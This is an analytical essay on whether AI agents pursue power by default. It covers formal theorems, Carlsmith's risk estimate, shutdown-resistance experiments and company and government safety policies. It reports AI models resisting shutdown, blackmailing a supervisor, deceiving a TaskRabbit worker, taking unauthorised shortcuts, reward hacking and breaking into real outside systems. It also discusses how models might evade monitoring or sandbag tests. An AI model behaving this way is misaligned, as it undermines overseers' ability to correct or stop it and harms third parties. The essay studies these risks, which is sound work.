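In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis while trying not to make it a tautology. He imagines an agent whose goals come from a random process that favours no outcome over another and rules out no set of goals except indifference to everything. The agent's power in a given position is the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain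 to choose it.

This covers several of the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same lottery over outcomes as if it had died, so survival doesn't narrow the range of lotteries available to it. Free information doesn't narrow that range either, because the agent can ignore it. Money and energy widen the range in many ways, though Tarsney admits that saying they help with every goal takes some idealisation.

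The results imply that the less an agent can expect from its present position, the more risk it should accept to gain power. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent can expect 0.5 from its present position and 0.8 from a more powerful one, and gets 0 if it tries to move up and fails. If p is the chance of failure, trying is worth (1 − p) × 0.8, so the agent should try whenever p is below 37.5%. If it could already expect 0.75, it should try only when p is below 6.25%.

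But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in such cases there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected value of each option for two kinds of agent.

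| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Predicting their choices requires knowing something about how they got their goals. Gallow and Thorstad reach much the same conclusion.

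Tarsney thinks the problem matters less for an agent that could get absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent would do better with such power than without it. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful can't expect that much, seeking power is risky and may rule out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney's argument is therefore strongest for a single system far more capable than everyone else, the same case in which Bostrom argued that a machine would want unlimited resources.

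Someone can have even absolute power without disempowering anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when people want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves it to other researchers to work out when disempowering people becomes a convergent goal. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, or that aligning those systems will be hard.

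### Which of the three claims?

The theorems support Goal Realization best. Staying switched on would help an agent achieve most of the goals it might have, if the agent is patient, shutdown is irreversible, and goals are counted the way Turner and colleagues count them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model supports the claim about resources, and Tarsney's supports it more loosely. Few of the argument's critics had denied that survival and resources would be useful to most agents. Zador and LeCun mainly objected that people had no good reason to expect machines to act on such incentives.

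The theorems support Goal Pursuit only with two additional assumptions. The system must choose actions for their consequences, and the process that gives it goals must not favour goals that make shutdown acceptable. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the first assumption considerably by replacing optimal agents with retargetable ones. But designers try to make the second assumption false, and a proof about all possible goals can't establish how often they will succeed.

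None of the theorems supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They don't model how much power would be enough for an agent, or any people whose loss it would have to weigh against its gain. A mathematician could add both, but the result would depend almost entirely on how much the mathematician assumes the agent cares about those people. Better evidence would have to come from trained systems.

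## What happened when the argument could be tested on language models?

By 2021 companies were training large language models, which learn to predict text and can then be trained to follow instructions and operate computers. Researchers could put such a model in a situation where the argument predicts it will avoid shutdown or gather resources, and watch what it did. But nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so someone first had to restate the argument for systems without one.

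### Six premises and a percentage

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to make the case without relying on utility maximisation. He replaced the maximiser with a system that has three properties. It beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. That model is good enough for the system to predict what would happen if, for example, it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off. Its goals needn't be simple or long-term, and they can change with the circumstances. The Go program AlphaGo doesn't qualify because, although it plans, its model of the world covers only the game of Go.

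Carlsmith states instrumental convergence as a hypothesis about these systems. If one of them sometimes plans strategically in pursuit of the wrong goals, we should expect by default that it will also, in some circumstances, seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. This is Goal Pursuit, but only for misaligned systems. Suppose a system that runs an electrical grid has a flaw in its goals that leads it to supply only one of two towns during storms. This behavior is misaligned and harmful, but the system isn't seeking power unless it does something like hack into other computers to improve its calculations or resist people who try to remove it from the job.

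Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce systems that never consider such plans, but they would have to keep overlooking something useful that they were able to see, which struck him as "a delicate dance".

The full argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
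|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
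| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Instrumental convergence is used mainly in the third and fourth premises. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit comes in only at the fifth, and Carlsmith didn't treat it as an automatic result of Goal Pursuit. He thought events would more likely than not stop short of catastrophe, even after a trillion dollars of damage. His percentages are judgements based on little data. The total ranged from about 1% to 40% depending on how optimistic or pessimistic the inputs were, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to over 10%.

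Carlsmith also addressed the objection that most people don't seem to seek power. He replied that how much power an agent seeks depends on how hard that power is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

He had little evidence from trained systems. OpenAI had trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although doing so earned no reward in itself. This behavior fits the description of an instrumental goal, but it appeared in a small game full of movable objects, and nobody was trying to train the agents out of it.

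### Learned goals

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann wrote in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that most earlier writers had relied on abstract ideas from classical AI. Their paper restated the argument for a neural network trained first on large amounts of text and then with human feedback. It replaced the maximiser with a policy that consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Those outcomes are the policy's goals, and they may differ from what the reward function scores. This avoids Turner's own later objection to the power-seeking theorems.

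Ngo and colleagues describe several ways in which training might produce the wrong goals. One of them makes instrumental convergence especially hard to test. Because many tasks require resources, training may reinforce getting resources so regularly that getting them becomes a goal in itself. The system would then gather resources out of something closer to habit than calculation, but it might look just like a system that had worked out that resources are useful.

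Like LeCun, Ngo and colleagues note that Russell's coffee robot needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. They therefore concentrate on "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods or in unfamiliar situations. As evidence that training can produce such goals, they point to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. This shows that a learned tendency can spread beyond its training data, but following instructions in another language is far from having ambitious goals.

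Omohundro had argued that an AI would protect its goals from change, and Ngo and colleagues describe how this could happen during training. Suppose training rewards action A, but the system's own goal favours action B. A short-sighted system chooses B, scores badly, and is adjusted until it chooses A. A far-sighted system that understands its situation chooses A from the start. Because it already scores well, training creates no pressure to change its goal, and the system can switch to B once training is over. If such systems exist, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a system will behave later than it seems.

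ICLR accepted the paper for 2024. It is a position paper with no theorem, and it goes further than the power-seeking theorems by arguing that misaligned systems might gain enough power to threaten humanity, a step it labels as speculation. It restates Bostrom's thesis almost unchanged in a discussion of policies, reward models and fine-tuning. Its acceptance fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing, but ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so reviewers may have found the subject more pressing.

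### Stated desires and adventure games

Arguments like these are easier to check one claim at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to separate claims, one of which is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. The early experiments on language models bear on that claim.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues asked language models what they wanted. Ngo and colleagues report that larger models, and models with more training from human feedback, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. This was unwelcome because developers were using feedback to make models better behaved. But models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines refusing to be switched off, and Ngo and colleagues note that some models adjust their output to match descriptions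 of AI systems in their training data. A model might therefore give the answer expected of a fictional robot without ever acting on it.

Alexander Pan and colleagues studied choices instead, using their MACHIAVELLI benchmark, presented at ICML in 2023. It consists of text adventures in which the player picks what a character does next, with labels for choices that gain power, deceive or cause harm. According to Ngo and colleagues, models trained to maximise the game's score took the most power-seeking actions. That is closer to what Omohundro predicted. However, the author of each adventure decides what earns points, and authors tend to reward ambitious heroes, so the models may have learned a convention of fiction.

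In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In one of their examples, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) call the benchmark narrow and say it conflates what models can do with what they tend to do.

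### Blackmail and a maths test

The best-known result of 2025 came from an Anthropic test of Claude 4, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Anthropic gave the model access to invented office emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

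*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticizes work of this kind by comparing research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper argues that the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human traits into their animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. At least the first two criticisms could apply to the blackmail case. It is a memorable story, and the emails supplied both a threat and the means to counter it, as a thriller would. The third criticism fits less well, because instrumental convergence is a theory that predicts a system with a task will avoid shutdown. However, we would also expect the model to avoid shutdown if it were completing a familiar plot.

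Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a plainer test. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown mattered more than any other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

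Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short investigation from July 2025, offers a more ordinary explanation. The company's interpretability team reran the test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. The model seemed to treat the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the team made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three leading models when the team explained that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted harder after hearing that.

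This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but the instrumental convergence argument never depended on one. Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch to finish its task, and Gemini kept answering for the same reason. The Google DeepMind explanation therefore partly describes instrumental convergence on a very small scale. It still counts against the argument, because if avoiding shutdown were as robust a strategy as Omohundro expected, one clear sentence shouldn't have been enough to stop it.

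A defender of the argument could answer that the sentence changed the goal. The models' only goal in the test came from the prompt, and a new prompt can replace it. A goal learned in training might be harder to replace, but the maths test can't show whether it would be.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The models weren't doing anything harmful, the test used a single task, and once the researchers had asked for compliance, most of the resistance came from one model. These are reasons not to use the test to predict a catastrophe. But they don't account for the original resistance rates of around 90%, and people who deploy these systems will often give them muddled instructions.

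### When the official route is blocked

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their benchmark with ambiguous instructions and role-play in mind. They gave ten models seven office jobs at a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service running when the budget falls short. Each job has an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the controls that are about to shut a machine down. Each job has eight versions, and every model tried each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

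The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The comparisons between versions are more informative than the total:

- When the approved procedure was blocked, shortcuts rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210, or from about 2% to 18%.
- When the prompt described success as critical, the rate didn't change at all.
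- When the shortcut was permitted, the models used it less if it didn't help with the job. The difference was 7.6 percentage points.

The last comparison comes closest to testing the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Only the shortcut's usefulness changes, while permission stays the same, and the models take the shortcut more often when it is more useful. The step still fails often. In the first comparison, the models left the shortcut alone in more than four runs out of five, even when they had no honest way to finish. In one blocked job, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and remarked that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished.

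Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed each positive case. They judged 83 to be deliberate shortcuts towards the task, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official route first. When they repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, 13 of 18 runs ended in a shortcut. Adding a reminder of the policy, or an approved way to report the problem, cut this to four. They found no sign of coherent planning against the user.

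The study has controls and counts, so it answers much of Summerfield and colleagues' complaint. But it doesn't establish convergence, as its authors acknowledge. That would take evidence that systems with very different final goals turn to the same means, and this study gave a few models a few similar jobs, in which they took whatever shortcut was available. Some of the shortcuts, such as submitting a job from a more privileged account, are also borderline examples of what Bostrom meant.

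Imitation may still explain some of these results. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew others were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human instinct to protect others, or have a general aversion to harming other agents. An agent that cares only about its task gains nothing by protecting an unrelated model. If models do so anyway, some of their apparent self-protection may also come from imitating human writing rather than from calculation.

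### 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest shutdown test so far, appeared in October 2026. It took recordings of AI agents and developers working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how a model continued. The test used seven models, 150 recordings, six kinds of request and ten positions for the request in each recording. The models also had a tool for checking whether a request came from the authorised operator, because an agent shouldn't stop for just anyone.

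With the tool available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version without the tool, and a test in which they hid fake stop requests in files the agent was reading. In that test, stopping in response to a fake request counted as an error. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

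| Model | Didn't comply, with a way to check | Didn't comply, no way to check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

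Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't check and none of those it could, and it stopped for only one fake request. That looks like caution about strangers. Gemini, one of the more obedient models, stopped for most of the fakes. A test that measured only obedience would have ranked Gemini well above Fable 5. Earlier shutdown experiments gave models no tool for checking requests.

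Doubt about whether the request was genuine explains only some of the failures to stop. On Terminal-Bench, the reason models gave most often was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures). But in the recordings of real developers' work, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine, and the most common reason given there was that the task came first (26%). When Kimi K3 was told that it had almost used up its budget and must stop at once, it responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On one set of tasks, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of the recording, though on Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle.

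Telling the model that its task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures on all three sets. The coffee-robot argument predicts this, since an agent whose task is cancelled has no reason to stay switched on. But the comparison is confounded because the cancellation message doesn't mention terminating the model, so a model that valued survival would also have had less to resist.

### Break-ins on the real internet

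In July 2026 the evidence extended beyond simulated office scenarios to real incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

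Anthropic published a much longer assessment in September, covering its three cases and a fourth it had missed. All four began as security exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left a connection open by mistake.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected its target to install. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so the model looked for money to pay for one. It eventually published the package without paying. Fifteen outside machines, probably all owned by security firms that inspect new software, installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real company's database.

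Nobody had told Mythos 5 to look for money or open accounts, and it had no use for either beyond the exercise. This is one of the clearest examples yet of a language model pursuing instrumental goals, and it did so at other people's expense. It is much weaker evidence for convergence, because all four incidents involved one company's models doing one kind of exercise, in which the task was to attack something. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders only after it tried to abort its task and found that it couldn't, which is nearly the opposite of a system trying to preserve its goal.

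Anthropic diagnosed two faults in Mythos 5: recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this might do harm, and biased reasoning. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When investigators showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the systems were real about 1% of the time.

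In July, Anthropic took Claude's statements more or less at face value, but later regretted making such strong claims about what the model believed. The same caution applies to the shutdown studies, because both Google DeepMind's account of Gemini and the list of reasons in *ShutdownMod* rely on what models wrote about themselves.

To get around this, the investigators reran the incident from chosen points with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

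Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but their effect faded. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It looks more like a habit of carrying on than like strategy, because a planner with a stable goal would give a rule the same weight whether it had read it just now or a few steps ago.

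Anthropic didn't find a definite cause, but it suspects that the model had learned reward hacking in training. Its best evidence comes from a simplified simulation of the OpenAI breakout, which investigators built so that models could complete the task only by attacking an outside company. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested attacked the company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

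Training seems to work in the other direction too. In another simulation, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and the company now considers that a mistake. Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results, though it had little to gain from such an unflattering conclusion.

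Recklessness and instrumental convergence explain different parts of Mythos 5's behavior. It looked for money because money would have helped, as in Goal Realization. It kept going when other people might get hurt because its training had left it with weak scruples. Thorstad says that whether an agent has scruples is what separates Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit. If the usefulness of resources were enough to produce this behavior, Mythos 5.1 should have behaved much as Mythos 5 did.

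Omohundro could reply that he had only predicted drives that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and that Anthropic was now counteracting them. That is fair, but it makes the prediction very hard to refute, because any model's good behavior can be attributed to its designers' care. The experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 also fits his prediction poorly. The ordinary models could have finished the task by attacking the company but didn't, and it took extra training in bad habits to produce one that would.

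## How did the argument enter company policies and government documents?

The argument appeared in a company document in March 2023, when OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the new model's risks. OpenAI listed "power-seeking" among the behaviours that might emerge as models improve. Citing Omohundro's 2008 paper and *The Superintelligent Will*, it wrote that the best plans for most possible objectives include seeking power, because power helps to achieve the objective and to ward off changes or threats to it. It also wrote that power-seeking "is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents", citing the two NeurIPS papers by Turner and his co-authors and work by Krakovna and Kramar.

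Both statements are about which plans are best, so they assert Goal Realization. They also go further than the theorems. Turner and colleagues had proved results about patient agents staying switched on in certain environments, but had only conjectured that such agents would gather resources. OpenAI gave a simpler justification in a footnote: a system will fail if it doesn't survive long enough or can't get the minimum resources its goal requires. That is true, but the minimum is often small, so the chess robot would have a reason to stay plugged in but not to take over a data centre.

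OpenAI then asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, to assess the risk. ARC's testers connected early versions of GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, and tried it on tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective overall at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

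In the cited papers, Omohundro and Turner asked what agents with many different goals have reason to do, while ARC tested whether one model could do certain things when told to. A model that can't copy itself isn't dangerous in that way for now, but its failure is no evidence about what a more capable model would try. Company policies since then have mostly started from ARC's question about ability.

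### From "power-seeking" to "loss of control"

ARC's testing team later became a separate non-profit, METR. In 2023 it proposed that AI companies adopt frontier safety policies, in which they name dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to precautions if a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

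OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Power-seeking isn't one of them. The previous version had a single sentence on alignment, which a critic called "extremely frustrating" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critic was pleased that the new version dealt with misaligned models inside the company, but thought the proposed safeguards were inadequate.

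In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and "loss of control". OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework was meant to show how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, including a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code lists the same four risks. In 2023 OpenAI had cited Omohundro to explain why it was looking at power-seeking. By 2026 it had a legal reason to address loss of control, regardless of whether anyone at the company found Omohundro's argument convincing.

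### "Instrumental reasoning" at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has changed its vocabulary more often. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a domain called "Autonomy", according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. By February 2025 the company's concern was "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Google DeepMind (2025) proposed automated monitoring for "illicit use of instrumental reasoning", and said it didn't know how likely such capabilities were to arise.

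Instrumental reasoning means working out the means to an end, as when a model books a flight before the hotel because flights sell out faster. Any useful assistant has to do it. But when Google DeepMind (2025) announced the next version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September, it described the framework's instrumental reasoning levels as warnings for when a model "starts to think deceptively". It also said models might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

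The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined two such levels, both labelled illustrative. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra precautions, the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". At Level 2, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The company planned to respond to Level 2 with more research.

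The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* drops Level 2. It keeps the definition of Level 1 almost word for word but renames it "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and moves it to a new class of "tracked" levels, meant for significant rather than severe harm. The higher levels now depend on how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement overall but noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

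### How the policy produces a decision

Suppose Google DeepMind has a new model and wants to release it. Under the April 2026 version, the part of the process that deals with misalignment runs as follows:

1. Staff test the model before its first external release, using "early warning evaluations". They try to give it suitable tools and enough computing power, so that they don't underestimate what it could do in practice.
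2. They judge whether it has reached the tracked level. It must be able to discover and use relevant details of its deployment, and to get around basic oversight, well enough that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control.
3. If the model hasn't reached this level or any other, the company deems the risk acceptable, because the model shouldn't have the abilities that a serious incident would take.
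4. If it has, staff assess the remaining risk from misalignment and repeat the assessment periodically. They may consider how the model tends to behave, what it can do, and how good the company's defences are. They have to include high-risk uses inside the company.
5. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

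The model passes the fourth step if staff conclude either that the safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google DeepMind can keep developing the model in the meantime, because the requirement applies only to external releases and high-risk internal uses.

People can follow these steps without believing that most intelligent agents would seek power. They only have to be unable to rule out that the model they are assessing would. Goal Pursuit becomes a question about one model's behaviour, and it comes up only after the model has passed a test of ability. This avoids most objections to the theorems, because it no longer matters how anyone counts possible goals.

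The second step tests whether a model can notice its circumstances and evade oversight, but a model that is good enough at this might recognise the test and do badly on purpose. The policy's periodic reviews and monitoring partly address this problem, but only for models that staff have already judged to be above the threshold.

### Sabotage

Anthropic usually calls this risk "sabotage". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still called this threat "Sabotage" in its February 2026 risk report, but by August it had changed the name to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

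The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the second name to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for goal-directed action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if its sabotage could plausibly and irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models inside AI companies, where they might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

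Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer should make a strong argument that it won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic allows the argument to be simple at first and to rest mostly on what the model can't do. As the risk gets harder to dismiss, the developer will probably need more, such as monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people.

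According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's main commitment in response to the argument about misaligned machines is now to publish an assessment of the risk.

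Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably contain the harm from milder kinds. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. Anthropic instead argues from evidence about particular models, and mostly uses words such as "somewhat unlikely" rather than percentages. The report also includes a review of this argument by Claude, one of the models being assessed.

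Omohundro's drives are still recognisable in the details. In another of its risk reports, Anthropic lists six pathways to catastrophe. In one, a model copies itself out of the company's control and operates by itself, as Omohundro predicted the chess robot would. Two others are hidden flaws in code that would help future misaligned models and poisoned training data for those models. Both resemble an agent protecting its goals by passing them on. The title of an appendix includes "power seeking" as the name of a test.

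Anthropic also writes plain-English instructions for the models themselves. In its constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. These instructions are an attempt to counteract the drives Omohundro described.

### What governments signed and wrote

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at Sunak's summit in November 2023. It mentions possible misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase covers both a chatbot that ignores its instructions and a machine that takes over the world, and the declaration doesn't explain why either would happen.

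The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is more specific. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible sources. This is closer to Bostrom's list of convergent values than anything in the company policies, though the chapter presents these behaviours as possibilities and doesn't claim that most agents would show them. Two months later, Google DeepMind wrote of models interfering with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, using the same three verbs in the same order.

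The match may be a coincidence, but policy language does spread this way. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, and that companies then rewrote their frameworks to fit the laws. METR (2025) released a template for these frameworks in November, drawn mainly from the EU code, and put it in the public domain so that anyone could copy the wording. METR warned that it didn't believe the document would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

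The International AI Safety Report is an evidence review chaired by Bengio and supported by many governments. Its February 2026 edition also uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report stresses that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are.

China has adopted the term "loss of control" too. In a 2026 interview with Zhang Yong, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), the governance researcher Nicolas Miailhe praised the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, for naming loss of control as a risk. The Straits Times article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same month that Chinese policymakers had been preparing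 for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

The strongest wording appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) said there were already signs of frontier models escaping human constraints. It added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that don't match human expectations, and there might even be major risks to human survival.

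Qing Yuan mentions the threat from machines with unexpected goals in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the text is about inequality between countries and unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan cites no AI safety research and doesn't explain why a machine with unexpected goals would threaten anyone's survival. Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation, but a reader could just as easily supply one from a film about hostile robots.

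Observers disagreed about how significant the essay was. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. He also notes that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

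### The wording compared

| Date | Document | Phrase | Support cited for it | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 System Card | "power-seeking" | Omohundro, Bostrom, Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and Kramar, Russell, Carlsmith | Goal Realization, for most objectives |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control" | None | None of the three |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | "loss of control" | None | Goal Pursuit, as a possibility |
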